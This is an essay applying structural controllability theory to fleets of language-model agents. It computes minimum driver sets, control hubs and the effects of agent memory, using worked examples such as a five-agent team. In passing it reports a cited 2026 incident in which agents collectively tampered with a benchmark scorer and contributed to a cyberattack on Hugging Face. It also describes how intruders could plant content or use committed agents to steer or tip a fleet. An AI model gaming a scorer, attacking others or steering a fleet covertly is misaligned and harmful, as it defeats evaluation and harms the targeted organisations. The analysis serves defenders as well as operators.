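# Structural controllability and the smallest set of AI agents that can steer a multi-agent deployment

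## What it means to steer a fleet of agents through a few of them

Structural controllability is a concept from control theory, which studies how chosen inputs can bring a changing system to a desired condition. It applies to systems with many connected parts, such as a power grid, a cell or an organisation, when an outsider knows which parts affect which but not how strongly. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) showed how to compute, from those connections alone, the smallest set of parts an outsider must send signals to in order to steer the whole network. The result assumes that the parts respond to one another linearly, in proportion to what they receive.

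Companies now run groups of AI agents that read one another's messages and act on one another's work. The connections between these agents form a network, so the structural controllability calculation can be run on it. Whether the answer means anything depends on how the agents respond to one another and on what the person steering them wants to achieve.

### From a group of agents to a graph

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it is given. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop: it reads messages, consults a memory, sends a message or takes an action, and starts again. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a review of the connections between control theory and language models, points out that this requires things the model alone lacks, including a record that persists from step to step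 and access to information from outside its training text. *INFA-Guard* (2026), which proposes a way to stop malicious content spreading between agents, describes each agent by its underlying model, role, memory and external tools, so two agents that share a model can behave quite differently.

A deployment, or fleet, is a set of agents that run together and can affect one another. Fleets vary widely in size. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) mentions Emergence World, a continuously running environment where groups of dozens of agents maintain shared institutions, and Moltbook, a social platform only for agents, which has hundreds of thousands of them. The paper also cites an episode in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those agents organised projects to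 tamper with the scorer of the benchmark they were working on, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

The interaction network is a directed graph with a node for each agent in the deployment and a link from agent A to agent B wherever A's actions affect B. *MOC* (2026), a study of communication among agents, uses nearly the same graph, with links that represent the flow of information. Conventions for the direction of the links differ. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) draws each link from the observing agent to the agent it observes, which is against the direction of influence. Anyone using such a graph in a control calculation has to reverse the links first, or agents that only observe will appear to be the ones that influence others.

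The calculation also requires each agent's state, which is the set of numbers that describe the agent at a given moment. Any short list of numbers drastically simplifies an agent that holds pages of text in its memory. *Graph-Theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Javed, 2026) uses one number per agent. Suppose a team has to decide whether a patch fixes a software bug. If an agent gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent, its state is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. An undecided agent has a state of 0, and one that gives "yes" a probability of only 20 per cent has a state of about −1.39. Log-odds suit the linear theory better than probabilities because the theory allows a state to take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

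An update rule is the function that gives an agent's next state from its present state and what it receives. Ilami and Heydari use a simple one to reason about agents playing economic games. In their rule, an agent's next action is a mixture of its own last action, the average of the actions it observed, and a target suggested by feedback from the game. Suppose the agent's last action and the observed average each get half the weight, and feedback gets none. An agent that last put 4 coins into a common pot, and saw two others put in 8 and 6, will put in 5.5 next. Ilami and Heydari call this a "linear caricature", which is fair, because a language model doesn't have to average what it reads.

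Last comes the outside input, which is anything that reaches an agent from beyond the network: an operator's instruction, a changed prompt, a web page that someone planted. If x lists the states of all the agents, the linear theory in its step-by-step form reads

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here A holds the link strengths, u(t) holds the outside signals at step t, and B records which nodes the signals enter. Liu and colleagues work in continuous time, but A and B mean the same thing there. A node that receives its own outside signal is a driver node. The person in control may vary the signals from step to step, and much of the theory's power comes from that freedom.

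### A team of five

A small example makes the definitions easier to test. A planner divides a task and writes to three workers. The workers write to a reviewer, and the reviewer writes back to the planner, so there are five agents and seven links. The workers don't read each other's messages, and the planner doesn't write directly to the reviewer, but every message affects its sender three steps later.

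Teams like this are ordinary. *BAMAS* (2025), a method for assembling teams of agents within a budget, includes one layout where a planner directs the other agents step by step and another where a critic sends work back until it finds no more faults. The team of five combines these layouts. Javed analyses a similar team, a ring of planner, coder, tester and reviewer in which the reviewer can reject the whole design and send the team back to the start.

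Write p, w1, w2, w3 and r for the states of the planner, the workers and the reviewer. With a linear rule and no outside input, the team obeys

p(t+1) = a · r(t)

w1(t+1) = b1 · p(t), and likewise for w2 and w3

r(t+1) = c1 · w1(t) + c2 · w2(t) + c3 · w3(t)

The organisation chart doesn't give the values of a, the b's or the c's, but it does show which terms are absent, and structural controllability uses exactly that information. These equations leave out memory, so each agent's next state depends only on what others sent it. An agent that remembers its own state also has a link to itself, called a self-loop.

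### Four goals that go by the name of steering

Liu and Barabási (2016) note in *Control Principles of Complex Networks* that disciplines use the word "control" to mean different things, and they use the strict mathematical meaning. The looser meanings also matter for fleets of agents, and it helps to separate four goals.

Full control is the ability to take the whole network from any state to any other in finite time. Liu and colleagues compare it to driving a car, where a few pedals and a wheel are enough to produce any speed and direction. For the team of five, it means being able to produce any five numbers, such as those for a planner convinced that the patch works, one worker convinced that it does not and another undecided. It does not include the ability to hold the team there afterwards. A network is structurally controllable if its wiring alone shows that full control is possible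 for almost all strengths of the existing links.

This requirement is hard to meet. Suppose only the team's planner receives an outside signal. Both workers receive input only from the planner, so from the next step on, w1 and w2 stay in the fixed ratio b1 to b2. No sequence of signals to the planner can make one worker confident while the other stays neutral. To count the driver nodes needed to overcome such obstructions, Liu and colleagues find a maximum matching, the largest set of links in which no two share a starting node or an end node.

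Attractor control has the more modest goal of bringing the network to any one of its own attractors, the states or cycles in which it settles and stays if left alone. The team might settle into agreement that the patch works, agreement that it does not, or an endless round of rejection and revision. Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016), in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, observe that attractors correspond to states of consensus when opinions spread through a social network, and that control in biological and social systems usually involves only states that occur naturally. The method they study overrides a node, fixing its state from outside whatever its neighbours send, instead of adding a signal to what the node receives.

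A linear network cannot have exactly two separate states where it can settle. It has one, none, or a continuous range of them. So if a fleet can settle on either of two rival agreements, its update rule is not linear, at least not over the whole distance between the two.

A third goal is to shift an average, or to set the states of a chosen subset and ignore the rest. Control theorists write the quantity of interest as y = Cx, where C picks out or adds up the relevant states. An operator may care only about the reviewer's verdict, because that is the team's output. *Structural Systems Theory* (2020), an overview of the field, credits Gao and colleagues with introducing the subset version, called target control. *The Controllability of Caenorhabditis elegans Neural Network from Larva to Adult*, a study of a small roundworm's nervous system, shows the difference with a chain of four nodes in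 which each affects only the next. Full control requires a signal at node 1, but if only nodes 3 and 4 matter, a signal at node 1, 2 or 3 will do. *Target control of linear directed networks based on the path cover problem* (Someya, Akutsu and Nacher, 2024) argues that in a system of tens of thousands of parts, controlling a pre-defined subset can be far more efficient than controlling everything.

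Results about controlling an average need more caution than results about controlling a subset. The signal to the planner, which failed to give full control, can set the average of the five states to any value at once. But a signal to any other agent can do the same by pushing that agent's own number far enough, even if the other four never move. A result about averages is informative about steering only if the average excludes the agents that the controller drives directly. Much of the concern about AI and public opinion involves a goal of this broad type. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes interventions meant to shift the distribution of beliefs across a population toward a chosen target.

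Finally, tipping means making a population abandon an established convention for another. This is usually done with committed agents, which hold one position and never update. Passaro and colleagues define the critical fraction as the smallest share of committed agents that flips the population in at least half of the runs. Tipping differs from both kinds of control above because the committed agents send the same thing at every step, they push toward only one outcome, and success is measured by how often the population flips. A fleet that tips in 60 per cent of runs counts as tipped, but that rate would be too low to count as control.

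A controller that can steer a network to every state can also steer it to the particular states that other goals require, provided the update rule and the means of intervention stay the same. Published node counts rarely share these conditions. Zañudo and colleagues compared the linear driver count with the number of nodes their override method needs for attractor control. Gene regulatory networks needed 75 to 96 per cent of their nodes under the linear theory and 1 to 18 per cent under overrides. For some networks of trust between people, and for networks inside organisations, the override method needed more nodes than the linear theory. Attractor control is the less ambitious goal, but it can require more nodes because the override method has to work for every rule in a broad nonlinear class, while the linear count has to work only for linear rules.

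### Who would want the smallest set

An operator would steer a fleet through a few of its agents to save time and money, since a person can read only so many transcripts and test only so many changes. *IF-MAP* (2026) ranks the agents in a team to decide whose prompts are worth rewriting. To compare its ranking with others, it passes the agents that each method selects to the same automatic prompt optimiser, so that differences in the outcome reflect the choice of agent and not the quality of the rewriting.

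Defenders also have limited resources, and checking everything that every agent sends would use a lot of them. *MAS-Shield* (2025) therefore analyses how the agents are connected to find the pivotal ones, and concentrates scrutiny on them. An intruder could use the same list to choose which agents to attack. Passaro and colleagues describe the critical mass of committed agents as a "social attack surface", meaning the number of hostile agents needed to overturn what a population has settled on.

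These parties have different tools. The operator can rewrite an agent's prompt or replace the agent, which comes close to an override. An intruder may only be able to place one misleading document in one agent's inbox, a signal that competes with everything else the agent reads. A small steering set is convenient for the operator but alarming for the defender, who in most companies is the operator's colleague or the same person.

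### What researchers have studied so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the matching theorem to a fleet of language-model agents, though some related work comes close. The argument here therefore draws on the theory and on experiments on related questions.

Engineers have long asked which members of a group should lead. *On Leader Selection for Strong Structural Controllability in Matrix-Weighted Networks* (2026) divides agents into leaders, which receive outside inputs, and followers, which update only through consensus with their neighbours. It requires control to hold for every admissible choice of non-zero link strengths, not just almost every choice. Its agents, however, are engineered devices with linear rules, and nobody chooses how a language model responds in the sense that a designer chooses how a robot follower responds. *On the Observability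 and Controllability of Leaky-ReLU Networks* (2026) drops linearity and bounds the smallest number of control nodes, but its nodes are still very different from agents that read and write prose. Each node applies a function with one slope for positive inputs and a shallower one for negative inputs.

Work on language models tends to address a different question. Javed represents a team as a directed graph with a linear rule, which is most of what the theorem needs, but then studies when the agents will agree and what a hidden prompt can conceal from the others. Ilami and Heydari steer a group of ten agents by changing its links. A manager decides which agents may observe which others, within a budget, and does not act on the agents directly. Over 1,080 episodes of six games, extra observation tended to help or do no harm where individual and collective interests broadly agreed. In a game where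 each agent was tempted to free-ride on the others' contributions, the group did best when no agent could observe another. *Agents that Matter* (2026) ranks the members of a team by removing or replacing them and measuring how often the team succeeds. This measures importance, and only indirectly control.

Control theorists have mostly studied one model at a time. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse an AI agent that sits inside a feedback loop and can retune or even redesign the controller. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, study networks, but with the language model as a slow supervisor above fast conventional controllers, and they find few formal proofs of stability even for that arrangement. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, surveys five bodies of research and concludes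 that each covers one scale of agency and largely omits the others.

The missing study still looks feasible. Liu and Barabási say control normally requires an accurate map of the network, a description of how each component behaves over time, and a way to influence some of the components. Biologists often lack the first two. An operator who logs messages already has much of the map and can influence agents by editing their prompts. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the agents' behaviour can be measured too. Outside small controlled experiments, researchers have to infer how a person responds to the people around them, but they can set the messages a language-model agent receives from its neighbours and record its reply.

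## How the smallest driver set is found in a linear network

Linear theory handles full control more completely than any other goal. If an outsider knows the link strengths, a standard test shows whether a chosen set of signals gives full control. The matching calculation requires knowing only which links exist.

### Kalman's test for known strengths

Liu and colleagues describe the network in continuous time by

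dx/dt = A x + B u

This differs from the step-by-step equation in one respect: the right-hand side gives the rate at which each state changes, and not its next value. Rudolf Kalman, who brought the idea of a system's state into control theory, published a test for controllability in 1963 that works for both forms. For a network of N nodes, it sets these blocks side by side in one matrix:

K = [B, AB, A²B, ..., A^(N−1)B]

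The network is controllable if and only if K has rank N, which means that its columns point in N independent directions.

The step-by-step form shows why. If every state starts at zero, the state after one step is B u(0). After two steps it is AB u(0) + B u(1), and after three it is A²B u(0) + AB u(1) + B u(2). Each block of K describes how a signal has spread after a certain number of steps. Powers of A higher than those in K add no new directions, so any state the signals can produce is a combination of K's columns. If the columns span fewer than N directions, some states stay out of reach however long the controller sends signals.

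If the team of five is listed in the order planner, workers, reviewer, and only the planner receives a signal, then B is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). One step later, the signal reaches the workers in the fixed proportions (0, b1, b2, b3, 0). It then reaches the reviewer as a single number, c1·b1 + c2·b2 + c3·b3, before returning to the planner and repeating the cycle. K has five columns, but its rank is at most three. The two missing directions correspond to the fixed ratios among the workers' states.

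This test is of little use for choosing where to send signals in a large network. The strengths are usually unknown, and even if they were known, trial and error could require testing up to 2^N − 1 sets of nodes. Liu and Barabási point out that rounding errors are also a problem, because K contains strengths raised to the power N − 1. In a network of 101 nodes, a strength of 0.5 contributes entries of about 10^−30.

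### From strengths to wiring

In 1974 the control theorist Ching-Tai Lin replaced the strengths with a pattern in which each entry of A and B is either fixed at zero, because there is no link, or free to take any value. The network is structurally controllable if at least one choice of the free values passes Kalman's test. If one choice passes, almost all do. The exceptions have zero measure, so strengths drawn independently at random from a continuous range would fail the test with probability zero.

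Lin proved that only two features of the wiring can prevent structural controllability. One is a node that no signal can reach along the links. The other is a dilation, a group of nodes that receives input from fewer senders than it has members, where outside signals count as senders. If the controller sends a signal only to the planner, the three workers form a dilation because the planner is their only sender. If the controller instead sends signals to the first and second workers, the three workers have three senders, the planner and the two signals, so they no longer form a dilation.

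Lin's theorem checks a proposed set of signals but doesn't find the smallest one. Commault and colleagues proved in 2002 that a maximum matching gives the minimum, according to Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2013), in *Structural controllability of complex networks based on preferential matching*. Liu and colleagues developed the result into a tool for large networks in 2011. In the form now known as the minimum input theorem, the number of driver nodes is

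N_D = max{N − |M*|, 1}

where |M*| is the number of links in a maximum matching. A node is matched if one of those links ends at it, and the unmatched nodes are the drivers. If every node is matched, the network still needs one signal, which can enter anywhere.

The formula holds because a sender can pass an independent signal to only one receiver. Links in a matching never branch or merge, so they form separate paths and closed loops. A signal enters at the start of each path and travels along it, and each loop needs only one more link to bring in a signal from outside. These structures, called cacti, have no unreachable nodes and no dilations, so by Lin's theorem a network that they cover is structurally controllable. With fewer signals than unmatched nodes, some group of nodes would have more members than senders, which is a dilation, and the network would not be structurally controllable.

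### The algorithm

To find a maximum matching, a program lists every agent twice, once as a sender and once as a receiver, and links each sender to the receivers it writes to. It then pairs linked senders and receivers, using each at most once. When a receiver has no free sender, the program looks for a chain of reassignments that would free one. The matching is as large as possible when no such chain remains for any unpaired receiver.

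The standard method, which John Hopcroft and Richard Karp published in 1973, needs at most on the order of √N × L steps for N nodes and L links. For 101 agents that all write to one another, L is 10,100 and the bound is roughly 100,000 steps. There would be about 2.5 × 10^30 sets of agents to check by trial and error.

### Three fleets without memory

The following counts assume that no agent has a self-loop. If every agent had one, the self-loops alone would complete the matching.

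In the team of five, the planner can supply only one worker, one worker can supply the reviewer, and the reviewer supplies the planner. The maximum matching has three links, so the team needs 5 − 3 = 2 drivers, which can be any two workers. If they are the first two, their signals reach the reviewer after one step and the planner after two, and the planner then passes them to all three workers. Since the controller can already set the first two workers separately, it can now give the third a value of its own.

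No smallest driver set includes the planner, even though it seems like the obvious agent to steer the team from. The calculation finds how many extra signals the network needs for the controller to move every agent independently of the others, rather than ranking agents by influence.

Adding one link can reduce the number of drivers a team needs. Suppose worker 3 starts sending its drafts to worker 2, and the program has already paired the planner with worker 2. Worker 1 then has no free sender, because only the planner writes to it. But the program can now pair worker 3 with worker 2 instead, which frees the planner for worker 1. The matching grows to four links, and the team needs only one driver, either worker 1 or worker 3.

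The second fleet is a coordinator that exchanges messages with 100 workers, who never write to one another. It has 101 agents and 200 links, but the coordinator can supply only one worker and needs only one worker to supply it, so the matching has two links. Full control takes 99 drivers, all of them workers. An operator who only wants to move the workers' average could do it through the coordinator alone.

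Finally, if 101 agents all write to one another, a ring that passes through each agent once is a matching of 101 links. One driver is therefore enough, and it can be any of the agents.

The last result is much more fragile than the other two. Suppose each agent gives every other agent the same weight w. If two agents receive no outside signal, the difference between their next states is −w times the present difference, whatever the other 99 send them. The controller can't influence that difference, so at most one agent can go without its own signal, and the count rises from 1 to 100. Liu and Barabási also give N − 1 for a fully connected network with equal weights. Equal weights are among the exceptions that "almost all" leaves out, but 101 copies of one model running on one prompt should have nearly equal weights. Small differences would restore control in principle, but the controller would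 probably need very large signals.

*Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), a survey of control with few inputs, describes a colouring rule for showing that control does not depend on the exact strengths. The rule starts by colouring the agents that receive signals. Whenever a coloured agent writes to exactly one uncoloured agent, that agent is coloured too. If the colour spreads to the whole network, control holds for every set of non-zero strengths. In the team of five, it spreads from two workers to the reviewer, then to the planner, then to the third worker. In the second fleet, it spreads from 99 workers to the coordinator, then to the last worker. The counts of 2 and 99 therefore hold for all non-zero strengths, while the fully connected fleet may need anywhere from 1 to 100 signals, depending on its strengths.

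### Driver nodes in real networks

Liu and colleagues ran the matching calculation on 37 real networks. Three of the four gene regulatory networks needed separate signals to more than 80 per cent of their nodes. Four networks inside organisations needed signals to 1 to 4 per cent, or one or two people in groups of 34 to 77, and a network of trust among 82,168 users of the website Slashdot needed them to 4.5 per cent. One might expect gene regulatory networks to be easier to control than social networks, since control is their function and evolution could have shaped them for it.

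These low figures don't extend to social networks in general. A network of votes among Wikipedia users needed 67 per cent of its nodes as drivers, the trust network of the review site Epinions needed 55 per cent, and a network of emails needed 43 per cent. The organisational networks are also very dense. The one from a manufacturing company has 2,228 links among 77 people, or about 29 outgoing links each.

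Liu and colleagues shuffled the links in each network to see which features determine the number of drivers. When they kept only the numbers of nodes and links, the driver share in the Wikipedia network fell from 67 per cent to 0.014 per cent. When they also kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links, the share stayed at 67 per cent. Across the 37 networks, this second shuffle usually changed the number of drivers little, so Liu and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on the degree distribution, meaning how many links in and out the various nodes have. In the Slashdot network, however, the second shuffle raised the driver share from 4.5 to 28 per cent.

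Their formulas show how the driver share depends on the average number of links per node, k, counting both directions. In a large random network where k is high, the share is about e^(−k/2). For a network with hubs, in which the number of nodes with k links falls off as k^(−γ), it is about

exp[−½ (1 − 1/(γ − 1)) k]

With an average of 10 links per node and γ = 3, these approximations put the share of nodes that must be drivers at 0.7 per cent in the random network and 8 per cent in the one with hubs. A fleet of 1,000 agents would therefore need about 7 drivers in the first case and 82 in the second. As γ falls towards 2, a few hubs link to almost every other node, and nearly every node needs its own signal. Liu and Barabási report that random networks in which every node has at least three incoming and three outgoing links typically need only one driver.

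Losing a link can also raise the number of drivers needed, in which case Liu and colleagues call the link critical. In the team of five, the only critical link is the one from the reviewer to the planner. Without it, the team needs three drivers (the planner and two workers). Most of the 37 networks had few critical links or none.

### Why drivers are often not the hubs

Liu and colleagues found that drivers tend to have few links in both real and model networks. This follows from the matching. A hub that receives messages from many nodes can be matched to any one of those senders, so it rarely ends up unmatched. But a hub can be the matched sender for only one node, so the other nodes that depend on it are left unmatched.

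But drivers don't always have few links. Zhang, Lv and colleagues observed that earlier studies had sampled only a few of the possible driver sets, and they wrote an algorithm that matches low-degree nodes first, so that high-degree nodes are left as drivers where possible. In a network of world trade, where 66 per cent of the nodes had 20 links or fewer, the algorithm found a smallest driver set that contained none of those nodes and 89 per cent of the others. In a few networks, even randomly sampled sets had drivers with at least as many links as the average node.

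The direction of the links explains much of this. If most links run from high-degree nodes to low-degree ones, few links run into the hubs, and the hubs tend to become drivers. A coordinator that gives orders to 100 workers and reads nothing back is always a driver, along with 99 of the workers. If it also reads the workers' replies, it is never a driver. An operator who records the instructions sent to a fleet but not the reports that come back would therefore wrongly classify the coordinator as a driver.

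### Several smallest sets

A network usually has more than one smallest driver set. The team of five has nine maximum matchings, which give three such sets, one for each pair of workers. In a fleet, an operator who lacks access to one driver may therefore be able to use another without increasing the number of drivers.

A control scheme is a smallest driver set together with the paths its signals take. *Control hubs of complex networks and a polynomial-time identification algorithm* (Zhang, Pan and Zhang, 2022) notes that no efficient method is known for listing every control scheme. But a program can find every node that is a driver in at least one scheme about as quickly as it can find a single matching. It can then reverse all the links and run the same search to find every node that ends a path in at least one scheme. The paper calls the remaining nodes control hubs, and signals pass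 through them whichever smallest driver set the controller chooses.

In the team of five, the control hubs are the planner and the reviewer. Neither is ever a driver, but interfering with either may disrupt every control scheme. Someone defending the team against an outside controller could therefore protect these two agents, which a list of drivers would leave out.

Another approach ranks the possible drivers. Zhang, Garas and Schweitzer (2019), in *Control contribution identifies top driver nodes in complex networks*, score each node by multiplying the chance that it belongs to a smallest driver set by the largest share of the network it can control as a driver. When they could use only some of the drivers needed for full control, choosing by this score controlled more of the network than the five other methods they tried, including choosing by number of links. No node scored above 0.1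 in any of the four networks they studied, which had 1,000 to 1,318 nodes each.

### Independent signals and touched agents

The minimum input theorem counts independent signals, and one signal may enter several nodes. In two separate rings of three agents, where each agent writes only to the next, all six links belong to the maximum matching, so the theorem gives one signal. But no link joins the rings, so the controller must send that signal to two agents, one in each ring.

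Pequito, Kar and Aguiar (2013), in *A Framework for Structural Input/Output and Control Configuration Selection in Large-Scale Systems*, give formulas for both numbers:

independent signals = max(m, 1)

touched nodes = m + β − α

Here m is the number of unmatched nodes. The network divides into groups whose members can all affect one another, directly or through others, and β is the number of these groups that receive no link from outside. α is the largest number of those β groups that can contain an unmatched node in a single maximum matching. For the two rings, m = 0, β = 2 and α = 0, so one signal must touch two agents. For the team of five, m = 2 and β = α = 1, so two signals must touch two agents. The number of signals always equals the number of agents they must touch when every agent can affect every other, directly or through others.

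One signal can control both rings only if the rings differ. If they have identical link strengths and the signal enters both at the same position, it can't change the difference between their states. Two copies of the same three-agent team may therefore need two independent signals.

For a fleet, the number of touched agents is often the more useful figure. Sending the same message to a second agent takes almost no extra effort, but reaching that agent may require another permission or, for an intruder, another break-in.

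Pequito, Kar and Aguiar proved that a program can efficiently find the smallest set of nodes that need direct input from the wiring alone. Olshevsky's *Minimum Input Selection for Structural Controllability* (2014) gives a method that takes on the order of N + L√N steps and lets the user rule out some nodes in advance. An operator could use that option to exclude agents that belong to another company.

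The problem becomes harder when the strengths are known. Olshevsky (2013) proved in *Minimal Controllability Problems* that finding the fewest nodes to touch is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. For some constant c, even guaranteeing a set at most c log N times the smallest possible size is NP-hard. The proof uses weighted sums of the network's states that evolve independently of one another. A signal can affect such a sum only through a node included in it, so the controller must touch at least one node from each sum. Choosing the fewest nodes that do this is a well-known hard problem called hitting set.

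For almost all link strengths, the smallest set found from the wiring is also a smallest set for the actual network, so the hard cases are among the exceptions. Olshevsky also showed that repeatedly adding the node that most increases the rank of K comes about as close to the minimum as any efficient method can guarantee. On random networks of up to 100 nodes, this procedure never needed more than two touched nodes, and Ballotta and colleagues report that one was enough in over 99 per cent of cases.

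An operator may also want to keep control when some agents ignore their instructions. *The Robust Minimal Controllability Problem* (Pequito, Ramos and colleagues, 2014) studies networks that must stay controllable when up to s inputs fail. Each independent sum must then include at least s + 1 touched nodes. This problem is also NP-hard, but when those sums all evolve at different rates, known approximation methods can find solutions close to the minimum.

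Finding the smallest driver set is even harder when the goal is only to move the network from one given state to one given target, rather than to control it fully. Ballotta and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Jadbabaie and colleagues on this problem. The set may be much smaller than the one needed for full control, but under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can guarantee an answer appreciably better than acting on every node.

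## How an agent's memory changes the count

The driver counts in the previous section, such as 2 for the team of five and 99 for the coordinator with 100 workers, are for full control of agents without memory. Real agents carry their context from one step to the next, so an agent's next state depends partly on its present one. If a worker has memory strength p, its rule is

w(t+1) = p · w(t) + b · c(t)

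where c is the coordinator's state and b is the strength of the link between them. With p = 0.8, a worker that receives nothing keeps 80 per cent of its log-odds at each step. In the interaction network, p is the strength of the worker's self-loop. If every agent has a different p, the 99 drivers fall to one. If every agent has the same p, the count stays at 99.

### One signal for any network

Liu and colleagues gave a node a self-loop only where the network data contained one. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, objected that nearly every real component has dynamics of its own. Without input, a neuron returns to its resting activity and a protein degrades, each at its own rate. Cowan and colleagues added a term −p_i x_i to the rate of change of node i's state, where 1/p_i is roughly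 the time a disturbance to the node takes to fade. Leaving the term out amounts to assuming that this time is infinite.

Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics of the 2011 paper and dispute only this assumption. They point out that in continuous time the self-loop strengths have the same sum as the network's eigenvalues, which are the rates at which its patterns of activity grow or decay. If there are no self-loops, the rates sum to zero, so a pattern that decays must be offset by one that grows. Such a network can't return to rest after a disturbance, whereas many natural systems do.

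Once every node has a self-loop, the self-loops form a maximum matching, because no two share a start or end node. One signal is enough, whatever the other links are. Cowan and colleagues also prove this without matchings. They connect one signal to every node, remove all the links between nodes and give each node a different p. The signal's effect then fades at a different rate in each node, so varying the signal suitably over time can bring the nodes to any combination of states. By Lin's theorem, if one choice of strengths works, almost all do, so the network remains controllable for almost all strengths when the links are restored. A second proof shows that the signal only has to enter the smallest set of nodes from which every other node can be reached.

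By this argument, one signal is enough to control essentially every network in the 2011 study, including the gene regulatory networks that seemed to need separate signals to more than 80 per cent of their nodes.

### How many agents the signal must enter

One signal may still have to enter many agents. If every agent has a self-loop, no node is unmatched, so the formula for the number of touched nodes, m + β − α, reduces to β, the number of groups that receive no link from outside. The controller must touch one agent in each of these groups. *Minimum Cost Input/Output Design for Large Scale Linear Structural Systems* (2014) shows that the controller can send the same signal to all of these agents, because only unmatched nodes require separate signals.

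In the team of five, every agent can affect every other, so touching any one of them is enough. The same is true when a coordinator exchanges messages with 100 workers, and the number of agents that must be touched falls from 99 to one. If the coordinator gives orders but reads nothing back, the number falls from 100 to one, and the agent touched must be the coordinator.

Memory helps much less if the 100 workers report to a coordinator that never replies. No worker receives anything from another agent, so the controller still has to reach all 100, although it can now send them all the same signal.

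### Fleets of copies

These results assume that the memory strengths are independent. *Structural Systems Theory* states the same condition for all the strengths in a network. Copies of one model running on the same prompt probably violate this assumption, because their memory strengths should be nearly equal.

If every agent has the same p, the matrix of strengths becomes A + pI, where I is the identity matrix. The second block of Kalman's matrix K changes from AB to AB + pB. The columns of B are already in K, so adding multiples of them doesn't change the rank. The third block becomes A²B + 2pAB + p²B, which again adds only multiples of earlier blocks. The same is true of every later block, so K has the same rank with and without memory.

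Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Intrinsic dynamics induce global symmetry in network controllability* that a network needs the same number of drivers whether all its nodes have identical self-loops or none has any. This also explains why the continuous and step-by-step forms of the theory give the same counts. A node without a self-loop keeps its state for ever in continuous time and loses it at once in the step-by-step form, but in both cases all the nodes have equal memory.

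Zhao and colleagues don't discuss AI agents, but their result applies directly to the coordinator with 100 identical workers, and it brings the count back to 99. Two workers that receive messages only from the coordinator are enough to show why:

w1(t+1) = p · w1(t) + b1 · c(t)

w2(t+1) = p · w2(t) + b2 · c(t)

Multiply the first equation by b2 and the second by b1, then subtract. The coordinator's terms cancel. If d stands for the weighted difference b2 · w1 − b1 · w2, what remains is

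d(t+1) = p · d(t)

Nothing the coordinator sends can change d. If d starts at 1 and p is 0.8, d falls to about 0.11 after ten steps whatever the controller does. A hundred workers have 99 independent differences of this kind, all fading at the same rate, and the controller needs 99 signals to set them separately. Changing the coordinator's memory doesn't help, because that memory doesn't appear in the equation for d.

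The terms no longer cancel if the workers' memories differ. Suppose both links have strength 1, the memory strengths are 0.8 and 0.5, and both workers start at zero. The controller can move the first worker to 1 and keep the second at 0 by setting the coordinator's state to 3.33 and then to −1.67. But if the memory strengths are 0.80 and 0.79, the coordinator's state has to be 100 and then −79. As log-odds, 100 is a probability about 4 × 10^−44 below 1. Nearly identical copies are controllable in theory, but no realistic message could separate them in this way.

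### Counting repeated rates

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Exact Controllability of Complex Networks*, give a rule that covers all these cases when the strengths are known. It relies on weighted sums of the states that, like d, evolve independently of the rest of the network. Without outside signals, such a sum is multiplied at each step by a fixed number λ, which is an eigenvalue of the matrix of strengths. If k independent sums share the same λ, a single signal can't set them separately, because it cancels out of k − 1 combinations of them. The controller therefore needs at least k signals. Yuan and colleagues prove that the largest such k is also enough:

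N_D = the largest value of N − rank(λI − A) over all eigenvalues λ

Here A includes the self-loops. For the coordinator with 100 identical workers, the eigenvalue p occurs 99 times, once for each independent difference between workers, and the other two eigenvalues occur once each, so the rule gives 99. When the strengths are random and independent, the rule gives the same number as the matching calculation.

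Equal links alone make little difference in a sparse network, so equal memories are a much bigger problem for a sparsely connected fleet of copies. Yuan and colleagues tested random directed networks of 5,000 nodes in which all links had the same strength. In one case, the driver share was 21.584 per cent under the exact rule and 21.576 per cent under the matching calculation. In undirected random networks, equal links began to raise the count only when more than about 99.4 per cent of the possible links were present.

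Differences in memory can reduce the number of signals needed for full control, even when all links are equally strong. If 101 agents all write to one another with equal strength, full control takes 100 signals when their memories are identical, but by Yuan and colleagues' rule it takes only one when all their memories differ.

Many fleets fall between these extremes because they mix a few models. In the random networks that Zhao and colleagues studied, the number of signals depended mostly on the most common kind of self-loop and was lowest when all kinds were equally common. The table applies Yuan and colleagues' rule to a coordinator that exchanges messages with 100 workers. The workers are divided equally into kinds, and each kind has its own memory strength.

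| Kinds of worker | Independent signals | Agents touched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 49 | 98 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

As the workers become more varied, the number of signals falls faster than the number of agents the controller must touch, because one signal can serve several kinds of worker at once, but the controller still has to touch all but one worker of each kind. An operator who replaces half of the workers with a second model halves the number of signals but leaves the controller with only one fewer agent to touch. If access to agents is the main obstacle, a mixture of models makes full control much easier only when almost every worker is different.

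*Obtaining Structural Network Controllability with Higher-Order Local Dynamics* (Peruzzo, Baggio and Ticozzi, 2025) calculates how many nodes in a network of identical parts need a memory of their own before given signals can control the network. The method finds the largest set of nodes that separate signal paths and closed loops can cover, and every node outside that set needs a different memory. If the signal enters the planner in the team of five, one path covers the planner, a worker and the reviewer, so the other two workers need different memories. If the signal enters the coordinator of 100 workers, 99 of the workers need different memories.

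### When memory holds more than one number

An agent's context holds far more than a single number, and this can restore control even when all the agents are copies. Peruzzo and colleagues prove that some networks of identical nodes can become controllable when each node holds several internal numbers, because signals that would otherwise merge at a node can pass through it separately.

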